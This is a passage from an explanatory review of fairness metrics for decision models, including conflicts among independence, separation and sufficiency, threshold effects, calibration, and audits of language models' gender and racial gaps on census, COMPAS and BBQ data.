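For scores, any two of the three families of measures conflict when base rates differ. Matsui Smola and Smola prove all three conflicts using averages like those above. They credit a 2023 textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan with earlier versions.

Independence requires the scores to have the same distribution in both groups, and therefore the same average. Calibration requires each group's average score to equal its base rate, which is 50% in one group and 30% in the other, so no score can satisfy both conditions. The argument also covers sufficiency in general, because a score that satisfies sufficiency becomes calibrated when each value is replaced with the share of people at that value who are qualified.

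If a score satisfies both independence and separation, the selection gap and both error-rate gaps are zero at every threshold. The identity for the selection gap then reduces to (p_A − p_B) × (TPR_B − FPR_B) = 0. Since the base rates differ, TPR must equal FPR, so qualified people score no higher than unqualified ones. Only a perfect score can satisfy both separation and sufficiency, as in the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues.

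A single yes/no decision leaves more room, mainly because predictive parity checks only the yeses:

| Pair | For a score | For a single yes/no decision |
|---|---|---|
| Independence and separation | The score must be useless | The decision must be useless |
| Independence and sufficiency | Impossible | Possible if only the yeses must be equally reliable |
| Separation and sufficiency | The score must be perfect | Possible if every yes is correct |

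Independence and predictive parity can both hold while true positive rates differ. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people and receive only 200 awards, 160 of which go to qualified people. The selection rate is then 20% in both groups, and 80% of the awards in each are correct. But the true positive rate is 32% in A and 53% in B, because A has 500 qualified people and B has only 300.

Separation and predictive parity can both hold if the model gives no awards to unqualified people. Suppose it gives awards to half of the qualified people in each group. The true positive rate is then 50% in both groups, the false positive rate is 0%, and every award is correct. Matsui Smola and Smola show that the only other case where both hold is a decision in which every yes is wrong. However, this model fails the stricter definition of predictive parity, which also covers rejections, because a rejected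 applicant is unqualified 67% of the time in A and 82% in B.

Equal opportunity is easier to combine with demographic parity than equalized odds is, because it applies only to qualified people. If group B got 240 correct awards and 260 wrong ones, its true positive rate and selection rate would match group A's, but its false positive rate would be 37%, against 20% in A.

### The Pokémon theorem

These conflicts all disappear when base rates are equal. But in May 2026, Matsui Smola and Smola published a theorem that applies even with equal base rates. They call it the Pokémon theorem, after the slogan "gotta catch 'em all". If two groups' data differ in any way, a model that passes every criterion on a finite list will always fail some other criterion.

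Each criterion here compares the average of some quantity in the two groups. Suppose everyone in A has 5 years of experience, while half of B has none and half has 10 years. Both groups average 5 years, so comparing averages shows no difference, even though nobody in A and half of B have at least 8 years. An analyst could also compare the shares with at least 8 years, but other pairs of groups would pass both checks and still differ.

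The proof represents the difference between the groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and each criterion as a direction in that space. The groups pass a criterion if the arrow is at right angles to its direction. Passing a finite list of criteria rules out only finitely many directions, so if the arrow has any length, it can still point in a direction that isn't ruled out. The groups must fail the criterion that points the same way as the arrow.

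Matsui Smola and Smola's claim that no finite checklist can certify fairness rests on a theorem about whether two groups have identical data. Real groups almost never do, so the theorem is a weaker result about fairness than it first appears. Any criterion that fails may be irrelevant to the decision, and it may describe the applicants rather than anything the model does with them. Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether a difference matters depends on the application.

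A finite list of criteria can also be complete if the question is narrow enough. The theorem applies only to data that can take infinitely many values; with only d possible values, d − 1 well-chosen criteria are enough. A yes/no decision combined with a yes/no true outcome has four possible values, so three criteria are enough. If the base rates, true positive rates and false positive rates all match across groups, so do the proportions in the groups' two-by-two tables, and the model passes every measure that depends only on those proportions. The analyst could still miss differences that the tables don't record, such as a model rejecting mostly older applicants in one group and mostly younger ones in the other.

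Matsui Smola and Smola also measured how many criteria it takes to detect most of the difference between real groups. They chose the criteria that capture the most variation in the data, without using the difference between the groups. Covering 90% of the squared difference took 2 criteria for black and white defendants in the COMPAS data, 12 for men and women in a standard income dataset, and 30 for white and non-white respondents in Californian income data. Because the difference is squared, the remaining 10% corresponds to about a third of the original difference. These criteria are mathematical directions, not familiar measures such as selection rates, so an auditor can't use these counts to decide how many ordinary checks to run. But after applying a single criterion built from the observed difference, they found no remaining difference that they could distinguish from noise. Looking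 at how two groups differ is therefore much more efficient than working through a standard list.

### Allowing small gaps

The impossibility theorems require exact equality between groups, which few practitioners expect. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) let the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the share of yes decisions that are correct each differ between groups by a few percentage points. Across many pairs of base rates, they counted 3,640 combinations of whole-percentage rates that met exact equality and 199,314 that met a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations passed as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points, especially when both were near 50%.

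The award pool, with base rates exactly 20 points apart, is a borderline case. If group A keeps a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, the best rates that a 5-point tolerance allows for group B are 85% and 15%. Then 255 of group B's 360 awards are correct, or 71%, which is 9 points below A's 80%, so the tolerance isn't enough to reconcile the measures.

A more accurate model could satisfy all three measures within a tolerance of 5 percentage points. Suppose 80% of qualified applicants in each group get an award, along with 10% of unqualified applicants in A and 5% in B. Then 89% of awards are correct in A and 87% in B, so all three gaps are within 5 points. But unqualified applicants in A are twice as likely to get an award as those in B, and the impact ratio is 0.61. When rates are small, a tolerance in percentage points can allow large relative differences.

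Bell and colleagues also used a computer to search five real datasets for a group of people whose selection would meet all three criteria. They fixed the number of people to select and allowed 30% of the selections to be wrong. For employment in New York, where the base rates were 44% for women and 49% for men, the search succeeded whatever the number selected. For a diabetes dataset with base rates of 90% and 45%, it succeeded only when 5–10% of people were selected. The search found no such group for one outcome on Ukraine's national language exam, even though the base rates were close, at 4% for female students and 11% for male students.

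Because the search used the true outcomes to pick people, it proves that an acceptable selection exists, but not that a model could find one without using those outcomes. Bell and colleagues are right that the theorems don't rule out approximate fairness, but a developer still has to test whether a particular model achieves it.

Tolerances help less with calibrated probabilities. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that meeting their conditions approximately still requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions, and the work of Matsui Smola and Smola can be used to quantify "nearly". Suppose base rates differ by 20 points, and the average probability for qualified people may differ by up to 5 points between groups, as may the average for unqualified people. Dividing 5 by 20 gives 25%, so calibrated probabilities must average at least 75 points (100 − 25) higher for qualified people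 than for unqualified people. In the award pool, they average only 36 points higher in A and 33 in B.

Fadina and Schmidt (2024), in *When fairness metrics fail*, object that small gaps in rates can still have large consequences. They prove that if the groups' joint rates of decisions and outcomes differ at all, one can assign values to the outcomes that make the disadvantage as large as one likes. This result depends on allowing arbitrarily large values. If the values are limited, the possible disadvantage shrinks in proportion to the gaps.

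In their college example, a college admits 80% of each group, so demographic parity holds exactly, but the share of admitted students who finish is 20 points lower in the protected group. If finishing is worth 170,000 in money and every other outcome is worth nothing, the protected group is worse off by an average of 27,200 per applicant. But a 20-point gap in completion is large, and a 5-point tolerance on predictive parity would have caught it. With a 5-point gap, the average loss would still be 6,800 per applicant, and the percentage alone isn't enough to decide whether that is acceptable.

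### Calibrated scores with equal-error decisions

Another way to avoid the conflict is to apply different criteria to the scores and to the decisions. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2021) requires the scores to be calibrated within groups and the yes/no decisions to have equal error rates across groups. The impossibility theorems don't rule this out, because they apply each pair of criteria to a single output.

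Calibrated scores can produce a given set of decisions at a threshold c if, in every group, the share of yeses that are correct is at least c and the share of noes that are correct is more than 1 − c. In the award pool, 80% of yeses and 80% of noes are correct in A, compared with 63% of yeses and 90% of noes in B. So the same decisions could come from calibrated scores at any shared threshold above 20% and up to 63%. The simplest such scores give everyone with the same decision in the same group the same probability. Successful applicants would get 80% in A and 63% in B, while rejected applicants would get 20% in A and 10% in B. The more detailed probabilities given earlier for the pool, with their threshold of 50%, also work.

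Reich and Vijaykumar applied the idea to COMPAS. They adjusted the scores, partly at random, to produce calibrated probabilities. The "high risk" labels based on those probabilities had equal error rates for black and white defendants.

They also simulated a lender that wants creditworthy people to have the same chance of a loan whatever their education, using survey data on whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utilities. The most accurate scores led to loans for 79.5% of creditworthy people with more education and 66.1% of those with less. The adjusted scores gave 72.7% in both groups, which lowered the rate for those with more education, and raised the lender's loss by about 3%. Removing sensitive information from the data instead worked less well, giving rates of 60.3% and 51.8% and a larger loss.

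Equal error rates in the decisions still don't make the yeses equally reliable, as Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge.

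## How does the decision threshold change the measured gap?

The same scores can produce a large gap at one decision threshold and a small one at another. Suppose a model's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) in each of two groups, with an average of 0 in group A and −0.5 in group B, and a standard deviation of 1 in both. Everyone who scores above the threshold gets a yes.

| Threshold | A selected | B selected | Difference | Impact ratio | A rejected | B rejected | B's rejection rate / A's |
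|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 (lenient) | 93% | 84% | 9 points | 0.90 | 6.7% | 16% | 2.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 31% | 19 points | 0.62 | 50% | 69% | 1.4 |
| 1.5 (strict) | 6.7% | 2.3% | 4 points | 0.34 | 93% | 98% | 1.05 |

The strict threshold gives the smallest difference in selection rates but the worst impact ratio. The difference is largest, at almost 20 percentage points, when the threshold is −0.25, halfway between the two groups' average scores. It shrinks toward zero at both extremes, where nearly everyone or nearly no one gets a yes. The impact ratio keeps falling as the threshold rises. These scores meet the four-fifths rule only if the organization selects more than about 81% of group A. A model could therefore meet the rule when a bank uses it to open routine accounts but fail badly when an employer uses it to fill a few jobs.

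At the lenient threshold, the impact ratio of 0.90 makes the gap look small, but the model rejects people in B 2.4 times as often as people in A. When almost everyone is approved, as with a basic bank account, the few refusals matter most to the people involved.

*Fair Tree Classifier using Strong Demographic Parity* (2021) points out that demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds are reliable only for the threshold at which they were measured. This is a problem for an employer that always selects the 2,000 highest-scoring applicants, because the threshold changes with each new pool of applicants.

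### One threshold for calibrated scores

Calibration doesn't prevent any of this. Here are the results for the award pool's calibrated probabilities, with both groups always facing the same threshold:

| Threshold | Selected (A, B) | Impact ratio | True positive rate (A, B) | False positive rate (A, B) | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100%, 98% | 0.98 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 97% | 3 points |
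| 15% | 100%, 38% | 0.38 | 100%, 80% | 100%, 20% | 80 points |
| 50% | 50%, 38% | 0.76 | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 0 |
| 70% | 50%, 6% | 0.12 | 80%, 16% | 20%, 2% | 64 points |

The model satisfies equalized odds at a 50% threshold only because of where these probabilities happen to fall. If the threshold rises to 70%, the 320 people in B with a probability of 60% no longer get a yes, and no decisions in A change.

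If two groups' probabilities have different distributions, their error rates will usually differ even when both groups face the same standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) call this the problem of *infra-marginality* in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. Whether the standard is the same depends on what happens to people whose probability is close to the threshold, but error rates also count everyone far above or below it.

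The same problem affects predictive parity. The award pool fails it at the 50% threshold (80% against 63%). The model applies the same threshold to both groups, so it is not more lenient with B, although the gap might suggest that it is. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) therefore recommends comparing the outcomes of people at the threshold instead of the average outcomes of everyone above it.

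*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) notes that two groups with equal base rates can still get yes decisions at different rates. For example, suppose everyone in one group has a 40% chance of being qualified, while in another group half the people have a 10% chance and half have a 70% chance. Both base rates are 40%, but with a threshold of 50%, nobody in the first group gets a yes and half of the second group does.

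A single threshold holds two groups to the same standard only if a given score corresponds to the same risk in both. COMPAS scores overstate women's risk relative to men's. In Broward County, Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than 50% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. A judge who detained everyone with a score of 7 or more would therefore hold women to a stricter standard than men. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women for this reason.

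A lender can discriminate even with calibrated scores and a common threshold. A bank that wanted to refuse black applicants could base its scores only on postcode, ignoring income and credit history. If black and white applicants within each postcode defaulted equally often, the scores would be calibrated. But if most black applicants lived in postcodes with high default rates, the bank would turn away many black applicants who would have repaid. This resembles *redlining*, an illegal practice in American lending.

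### Separate thresholds for each group

An organization can instead set a separate threshold for each group to equalize a measure. In the example with normal scores, a threshold half a standard deviation lower for group B gives equal selection rates, however strict the thresholds are. Hardt and colleagues worked out how to equalize error rates in this way without retraining the model. Their method needs past data on scores, groups and true outcomes to set the thresholds. After that, it needs only each person's score and group.

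For equal opportunity, the organization picks one threshold per group so that the true positive rates match, which is always possible if scores vary smoothly. Equalized odds is harder because two rates have to match at once, and the two groups' error-rate curves may not cross at a useful point. Hardt and colleagues solve this by randomizing. A group can have two thresholds. Everyone above the higher one gets a yes, everyone below the lower one gets a no, and those in between get a yes with a fixed probability.

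Randomizing usually worsens decisions about the group for which the model works better. For example, a model might give awards to 20% of unqualified applicants in both groups, but to 80% of qualified applicants in A and only 70% in B. If B's decisions can't be improved, A's true positive rate has to fall to 70%. The organization can do this by deciding a randomly chosen sixth of A's applications through a lottery with a 20% chance of winning. A's 500 qualified applicants then receive 350 awards instead of 400, and nobody in B gains anything. In general, equalized odds limits the model's performance in every group to what it can achieve in the worst-served group. Hardt and colleagues intend the condition to put the burden of poor prediction on the organization in this way.

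Corbett-Davies and Goel object that a high false positive rate needn't mean poor predictions. They estimated the risk of arrest for a violent offence in the Broward data. The *AUC*, a common measure of how well scores separate people, is the chance that a random person with a positive outcome has a higher score than a random person without one. The AUC of their estimates was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, even though the false positive rate was much higher for black defendants. When they blurred the scores of black defendants enough to close the gap in false positive rates, the AUC for that group fell to 0.57, barely better than chance.

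More arrests can also lower a false positive rate. If the police in Broward County had arrested another 1,000 black people for minor drug offences, and all of them had received low scores and not reoffended, the false positive rate for black defendants in the COMPAS counts would have dropped from 45% to 29%. The scores would look fairer to black defendants by this measure, even though the police had arrested more black people.

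The paper's case for a single threshold rests on costs and benefits. If detaining a defendant costs c and preventing a violent crime is worth b, detention is worthwhile when the risk r is greater than c/b. If b is four times c, the threshold is 25%, whatever the defendant's race. Equalizing false positive rates in Broward at the lowest cost would require thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. (These two figures are swapped from the order printed in the paper, because the printed order would widen the gap and the paper's next sentence treats the white threshold as too strict.) Equalizing detention rates would require thresholds of 16% and 31%, respectively.

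With these thresholds, a court would detain a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a black defendant with a 30% risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that both groups could be worse off. The court would detain some white defendants needlessly, and black communities would suffer more violence, since most victims of violent crime know the offender.

The calculation is sound, but it assumes that detention does the same harm to everyone and that arrest records measure violence equally well in both groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that detaining black defendants might do more social harm, which could justify separate thresholds. They also accept that arrest records can exaggerate risk, especially for minor offences. They show that equalising error rates involves a trade-off, but someone who rejects the 25% figure for either group can still reject their conclusion.

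### Measures that cover every threshold

Unfairness can also be measured without choosing a single threshold. Demographic parity holds at every threshold only if the groups' scores have the same distribution. *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification* (2020) uses this condition as a stricter definition of fairness, along with a version for equalized odds that compares the scores of people with the same true outcome. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) uses the distance between the groups' score distributions to measure how far a model is from meeting such conditions.

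One simple version averages the gap in selection rates over all thresholds from 0 to 1. In the award pool, the gap is 2 points for thresholds up to 10%, 62 points up to 20%, 12 points up to 60%, 44 points up to 80%, and zero above that. Weighting each gap by the width of its range gives an average of 20 points, which is also the difference between the base rates. The two match because the average gap always equals the difference between the groups' average scores, and calibrated scores average out to the base rate. So for a calibrated model, this measure adds no information beyond the gap in base rates.

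The average can also hide gaps in opposite directions. In the example where both base rates are 40%, one group gets more yeses at thresholds between 10% and 40%, and the other gets more between 40% and 70%. The average gap is zero. Ignoring the signs gives an average of 30 points but doesn't show which group gets fewer yeses. Both versions give equal weight to every threshold, including those no organization would use.

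In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) recommend checking two other properties across groups: calibration and the ability to distinguish people with different outcomes (measured, for example, by AUC). They reject separation as a requirement for scores because, as Kleinberg and colleagues showed, it conflicts with calibration when base rates differ.

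The award pool does well on both checks, with perfectly calibrated probabilities and an AUC of 0.80 in A and 0.81 in B. Yet the impact ratio ranges from 0.98 to 0.12 depending on the threshold. Petersen and colleagues also warn about this and suggest comparing a group's share of the people selected with its share of the people who have the outcome. Group B has 37.5% of the qualified applicants and would receive 49% of the awards at a threshold of 5%, 28% at 15%, 43% at 50% and 11% at 70%. Scores can be equally informative about both groups and still lead to very unequal decisions, so an auditor also needs to know the threshold.

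### Top answers and sampled answers

A language model gives a probability to each possible answer. An application can turn P(yes), the probability of a yes, into a decision in two main ways. It can choose the more likely answer, which for a yes/no question means using a threshold of 0.5, or it can *sample*, drawing an answer at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1, a P(yes) of 0.7 produces a yes 70% of the time.

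The two methods can give very different gaps. In this example, everyone in a group has the same probability:

| P(yes) in A | P(yes) in B | Gap using the top answer | Gap when sampling at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.48 | 100 points | 4 points |
| 0.90 | 0.86 | 0 | 4 points |

Lower temperatures push each probability away from 0.5, which brings the results closer to those from always taking the model's most likely answer. If the probability of a yes is 0.52 for one group and 0.48 for the other, the gap is 8 points at temperature 0.5 and 38 points at temperature 0.1.

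Sampling at temperature 1 has the same effect as giving each person a random threshold between 0 and 1, so the expected gap is the average gap over all thresholds. If a language model produced the award probabilities, acting on the top answer would give a 12-point gap in selection rates, and sampling would give a 20-point gap. The equalized odds difference would go from zero to 15 points, because the true positive rates would be 68% in A and 53% in B. Sampling would also make fewer correct decisions, 680 in A and about 719 in B instead of 800 in each. Two identical applicants could get different answers.

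An auditor who compares average probabilities between groups measures the gap for an application that samples each answer from the model's probabilities. If the real application always acts on the most probable answer, its gap could be much larger or smaller.

### Havinga's test of six decision models

Havinga measured both the probabilities and the top answers. He tested Jev and five open decision models: Perplexity's pplx-decider, Cloudflare's clef-flash, IBM's granite-switch, Palmer's Kev and Liquid AI's d1. All six answered the 9,450 requests built from Tamkin and colleagues' 70 questions, in which a yes is always the favorable answer. For every combination of question, age and race, he subtracted the man's result from the woman's.

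He compared the probabilities using *log-odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale on which a fixed step changes a probability most near 0.5 and least near 0 or 1. Five models favored women by 0.05 to 0.10 in log-odds, all statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. d1 also favored women, by 0.018, but the difference was not significant. These effects are small. A step of 0.10 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.525, or 0.90 to 0.909, and no model's average P(yes) was more than 1.5 percentage points higher for women. The same five models also favored non-binary people over men, most strongly in pplx-decider, where the difference was 0.21, enough to raise 0.50 to 0.55. Two models, granite-switch and clef-flash, favored a 20-year-old over a 100-year-old by more than the gender difference.

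Swapping the man for a woman changed the top answer in 1% to 3.5% of the 3,150 pairs (34 to 110 pairs), depending on the model. Most changes favored the woman, but pplx-decider's were mixed and d1's more often favored the man. Some of Jev's changes could be random variation between calls.

These counts depend on how many probabilities lie near 0.5. Granite-switch's average P(yes) was 0.90, so most of its pairs were too far above the threshold for a small shift to change the decision. An application that required a P(yes) of 0.9 might produce many more changed decisions from the same probabilities. Havinga sensibly recommends that auditors use the application's own threshold.

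In other tests, the top answers exaggerated a modest preference in the probabilities. Clef-flash was asked to guess whether a girl, a boy or a non-binary child wrote a phrase with no gender clue. When only "girl" and "boy" are counted, "girl" had an average probability of 0.59 but made up 89% of the top answers.

#### The confidence gate

The makers of these models advise acting only on confident answers. Havinga tested a *confidence gate* based on an example in TypeSafe's documentation. For k options, confidence is (k × the top probability − 1) / (k − 1), and the gate keeps answers with a confidence of at least 0.5. So the top answer must have a probability of at least 0.75 with two options and 0.67 with three.

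In the decision task, only one of the changed pairs, from clef-flash, had a confident answer for both people. But the gate can still treat men and women differently. If a woman's P(yes) is 0.76 and a man's is 0.74, the application approves her automatically and sends him for review. That pair doesn't count as changed, because the top answer is yes for both. The gate replaces a threshold at 0.5 with thresholds at 0.25 and 0.75, and the resulting gap depends on the people who review the remaining cases.

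Havinga's result on stereotypes comes from BBQ (the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering), not from decisions about applicants. In BBQ, the model is asked which of two people a description fits, sometimes without enough information to tell. For example, it may be told only that a man and a woman were late for a meeting, then asked who was the secretary. The right answer is "unknown", and choosing the woman, who fits the stereotype, is a biased error.

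| Model | Answers naming a person | Kept by the gate | Stereotyped share before | Stereotyped share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| granite-switch | 347 | 212 | 76% | 85% |
| clef-flash | 190 | 79 | 76% | 85% |
| pplx-decider | 43 | 16 | 81% | 100% |
| d1 | 124 | 30 | 72% | 67% |

The gate reduced the number of stereotyped answers in every model that gave any. None of Kev's answers that named a person passed the gate, and Jev never named one. For granite-switch, the number of stereotyped answers fell from about 264 to 180. But in three models, the errors that passed the gate were more likely to be stereotyped, so a user who trusted confident answers more would be trusting a more biased set.

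A larger test suggests that this effect varies between models. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, tested twelve models on all eleven BBQ categories and compared answers with confidence above 0.7 to those below 0.5. The confident answers were more stereotyped in 20 of 22 comparisons for Cloudflare's two Clef models, but less stereotyped in all 11 for Jev.

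They also found that top answers can hide a preference as well as exaggerate one. Jev chose "unknown" for 99.5% of the questions that lacked enough information, so its top answers showed almost no bias. But the rest of its probability leaned toward the person who fit the stereotype in all eleven categories. When asked whether a judge or a line cook spoke proper English, it gave "unknown" a probability of 0.64, the judge 0.36 and the cook 0. An application that used the top answer would never name the judge here, while one that sampled from these probabilities would do so 36% of the time. Clef-flash's top answers made its bias look worse. On questions about disability, its bias score (maximum 100) was 59.6 when calculated from top answers and about 46 when calculated from probabilities.

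### Is P(yes) calibrated?

A threshold of 0.5 means "more likely than not" only if P(yes) is calibrated. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, tested calibration on US census data, where the true outcomes are known. They gave 17 language models ten facts about each person and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. The models chose between two lettered answers, and the researchers averaged the probabilities over both orders of the answers.

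*Expected calibration error* is calculated by sorting people into ten ranges by predicted probability and finding the gap in each range between the average probability and the share who actually earned that much. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of people in each range. It was between 0.14 and 0.63 for the language models, compared with 0.03 for a simple statistical model trained on the census data.

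Poor calibration made the 0.5 threshold a bad choice for models that ranked people well. The instruction-trained Llama 3 8B had an AUC of 0.85, better than the simple model's 0.79, but was right about only 62% of people, compared with 74% for the simple model. The instruction-trained Gemma 7B had an AUC of 0.84, but it predicted a high income for nearly everyone and was right 37% of the time. A model that predicts yes for everyone has no gap in selection rates between any two groups. With a higher threshold, Gemma's probabilities could separate people by income, and a gap could appear.

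Instruction training generally made calibration worse. Models without it tended to give probabilities too close to 0.5, while those with it often gave probabilities near 0 or 1, even when the supplied facts were only weak evidence of income. This should also affect group gaps, because a small difference between groups can change many top answers when most probabilities are near 0.5. Acting on the top answer and sampling give similar results when most probabilities are near 0 or 1.

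Asking the instruction-trained models to state a probability as a number usually reduced their error. GPT-4o mini's error fell from 0.24 to 0.05, while its AUC fell slightly, from 0.85 to 0.83. But an application that bases its decisions on the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" doesn't get this benefit.

In some models, calibration also differed by race. Among people with the same true chance of a high income, the instruction-trained Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people probabilities that were on average 0.17 lower than those it gave Asian people. In Yi 34B, the difference was 0.13. If Mixtral's probabilities were right for Asian people, and the shift were the same throughout, a Black person would need a 67% chance of a high income to reach a threshold of 0.5. Cruz and colleagues chose these two models as the worst cases. Most of the others showed no such striking difference, and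 in some models without instruction training, the difference tended to be in the opposite direction.

Later work has found smaller errors, but on different tasks. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) used GPT-4o to infer Florida voters' racial or ethnic group from their names. Its raw probabilities were overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.16. The error was 0.10 for BISG, a standard method based on surnames and census data. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), OpenAI's decision model had an error of 0.09. Temperature scaling, a correction that here made overconfident probabilities less extreme, cut this to 0.04. Jev needed a correction of about the same strength.

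Temperature scaling never changes the top answer to a yes/no question, so it can change decisions, and therefore the measured gap, only at thresholds other than 0.5. A correction as strong as those two models needed lowers a P(yes) of 0.80 to 0.73, which no longer passes a threshold of 0.75.

A correction may not transfer to new data either. *Beyond Ranking* (2026) compared human judgments of whether a document was relevant to a search with decision models' probabilities that it was. On a collection from 2021, all three models' probabilities were too high. A correction fitted to 2019 data removed much of this error, but high probabilities remained somewhat too high. The corrected Jev and an open model with 27 billion parameters did about equally well on the 2021 collection, while a smaller open model did worse.

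These later figures describe overall calibration, so they provide little evidence about fairness between men and women or between races. There is some evidence of differences between languages. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) reports that a single confidence threshold lets through different shares of inputs in different languages, and that translating the inputs first narrows the difference.

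## What happens when language models decide on records whose true outcomes are known?

To measure a language model's true and false positive rates, researchers give it records of real people whose outcomes are known. A program turns each row of a table into a line of text, and the model predicts the outcome. Researchers usually use Adult, a set of about 49,000 records from the 1994 US census, in which the outcome is whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They count a prediction of high income as a yes, although nobody gains or loses anything from it.

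### The DecodingTrust tests

DecodingTrust (Wang et al., 2023) tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on records with known outcomes. Each prompt listed facts about one person, including sex and race. The test sets contained 200 people, chosen so that the base rates of men and women differed by 0, 50 or 100 percentage points.

The set with equal base rates is the most informative, because a perfect model would select men and women equally often. GPT-3.5 had a selection gap of 17 points and an equalized odds difference of 20 points. GPT-4's figures were 21 and 26. Between black and white people, the selection gap was 14 points for GPT-3.5 and 16 for GPT-4. Because the base rates are equal, all these gaps come from unequal error rates. With only 200 people, the small differences between the two models could be chance.

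In the set with a 100-point difference, every man had a high income and no woman did. GPT-3.5 was right about 73% of people and had a selection gap of 46 points, while GPT-4 was right about 85.5% and had a gap of 71 points. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. But in this test set the two figures are the same measurement. A yes is right for every man and wrong for every woman, so with equal numbers of each:

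Accuracy = (1 + selection gap) / 2

A gap of 0.46 gives 73%, and a gap of 0.71 gives 85.5%. A perfect model would have a gap of 1. This is an extreme case of the base-rate identity, which splits a selection gap into parts due to base rates and error rates. When base rates differ, a model that is better at telling high earners from low earners will have a larger selection gap, even if it treats men and women with the same income alike.

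The equalized odds difference can't answer this question because the test set has no low-earning men or high-earning women, so there is no false positive rate for men and no true positive rate for women. DecodingTrust nevertheless reports values of 0.49 for GPT-3.5 and 0.95 for GPT-4, which are consistent with counting the missing rates as zero. If so, GPT-4 said yes to 95% of the men and 24% of the women, which matches its 71-point gap.

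#### Examples in the prompt

A second experiment kept the base rates in the test set equal and put 32 solved examples in the prompt. This time the base rates of men and women differed among the examples:

| Base-rate gap in the examples | GPT-3.5: accuracy | Selection gap | Equalized odds difference | GPT-4: accuracy | Selection gap | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.5% | 3 points | 6 points | 72.0% | 10 points | 12 points |
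| 50 points | 69.5% | 3 points | 6 points | 78.5% | 11 points | 14 points |
| 100 points | 70.5% | 12 points | 20 points | 79.0% | 28 points | 34 points |

Both models' gaps clearly increased when all the men and none of the women in the examples earned a high income, but barely changed when the high-income rates of men and women in the examples differed by 50 points. Even with the most skewed examples, GPT-3.5's selection gap was smaller than the 17 points it had with no examples. For GPT-4, balanced examples halved the selection gap and the most skewed ones widened it.

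Wang and colleagues also report that balanced examples help when base rates in the test set differ by 50 points. GPT-3.5's selection gap falls from 31 points with no examples to 25 with 16 examples and 19 with 32, while its accuracy falls from 68.5% to 63.5%. They report a much larger improvement in the gap because they use a starting figure of 46 points, which comes from the test set where base rates differ by 100 points.

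*DemoShapley* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment on a version of ChatGPT, using examples that had raised the model's accuracy when added to earlier prompts. With 32 examples, the selection gap grew from 8 points when the examples were balanced to 12 when they were completely skewed, while accuracy stayed at about 72–73%. The published results for 16 balanced examples, a selection gap of 2.9 points and an equalized odds difference of 1.6, can't be right, because the selection gap can't exceed the equalized odds difference when base rates are equal.

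### Newer models compared with conventional ones

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with four conventional kinds of model, such as logistic regression, trained on the records. It used Adult, the COMPAS data and 30,000 records of credit customers. A yes predicts high income in Adult, no rearrest in COMPAS and no default in the credit records. The table compares the conventional models' average results with those of GPT-4o mini, which was given no examples. None of these models was corrected for bias.

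| Records and groups | Conventional: accuracy | Selection gap | Equal opportunity difference | GPT-4o mini: accuracy | Selection gap | Equal opportunity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 85% | 18 points | 10 points | 77% | 26 points | 18 points |
| Adult, race | 85% | 10 points | 8 points | 77% | 21 points | 16 points |
| COMPAS, sex | 65% | 28 points | 22 points | 64% | 24 points | 15 points |
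| COMPAS, race | 65% | 29 points | 24 points | 64% | 61 points | 78 points |
| Credit, sex | 81% | 2 points | 1 point | 78% | 9 points | 19 points |
| Credit, age | 81% | 5 points | 3 points | 78% | 2 points | 2 points |

GPT-4o mini had the larger selection gap in four of the six comparisons. The result for race in the COMPAS data is by far the worst. There, GPT-4o mini was about as accurate as the conventional models, but its selection gap was twice as large. A perfect model would have a gap of about 12 percentage points, the difference between the base rates of black and white defendants, so base rates alone don't explain the gap. Among defendants with no new arrest, the share GPT-4o mini cleared was 78 percentage points higher for one racial group than for the other.

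More capable models were more accurate but no better on the gap. On Adult, again without examples, GPT-5 was right about 83% of people and Qwen3-Max-Thinking about 82%. Qwen's selection gap between men and women was 25 points, almost the same as GPT-4o mini's 26. Li and colleagues then applied eight bias-reduction methods to the conventional models and eight to the language models. The conventional models' average gap was 11 points, about half the average for GPT-5, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, DeepSeek v3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training a language model on all the records, instead of showing it 16 examples, improved its results but did not make it significantly fairer than the conventional models.

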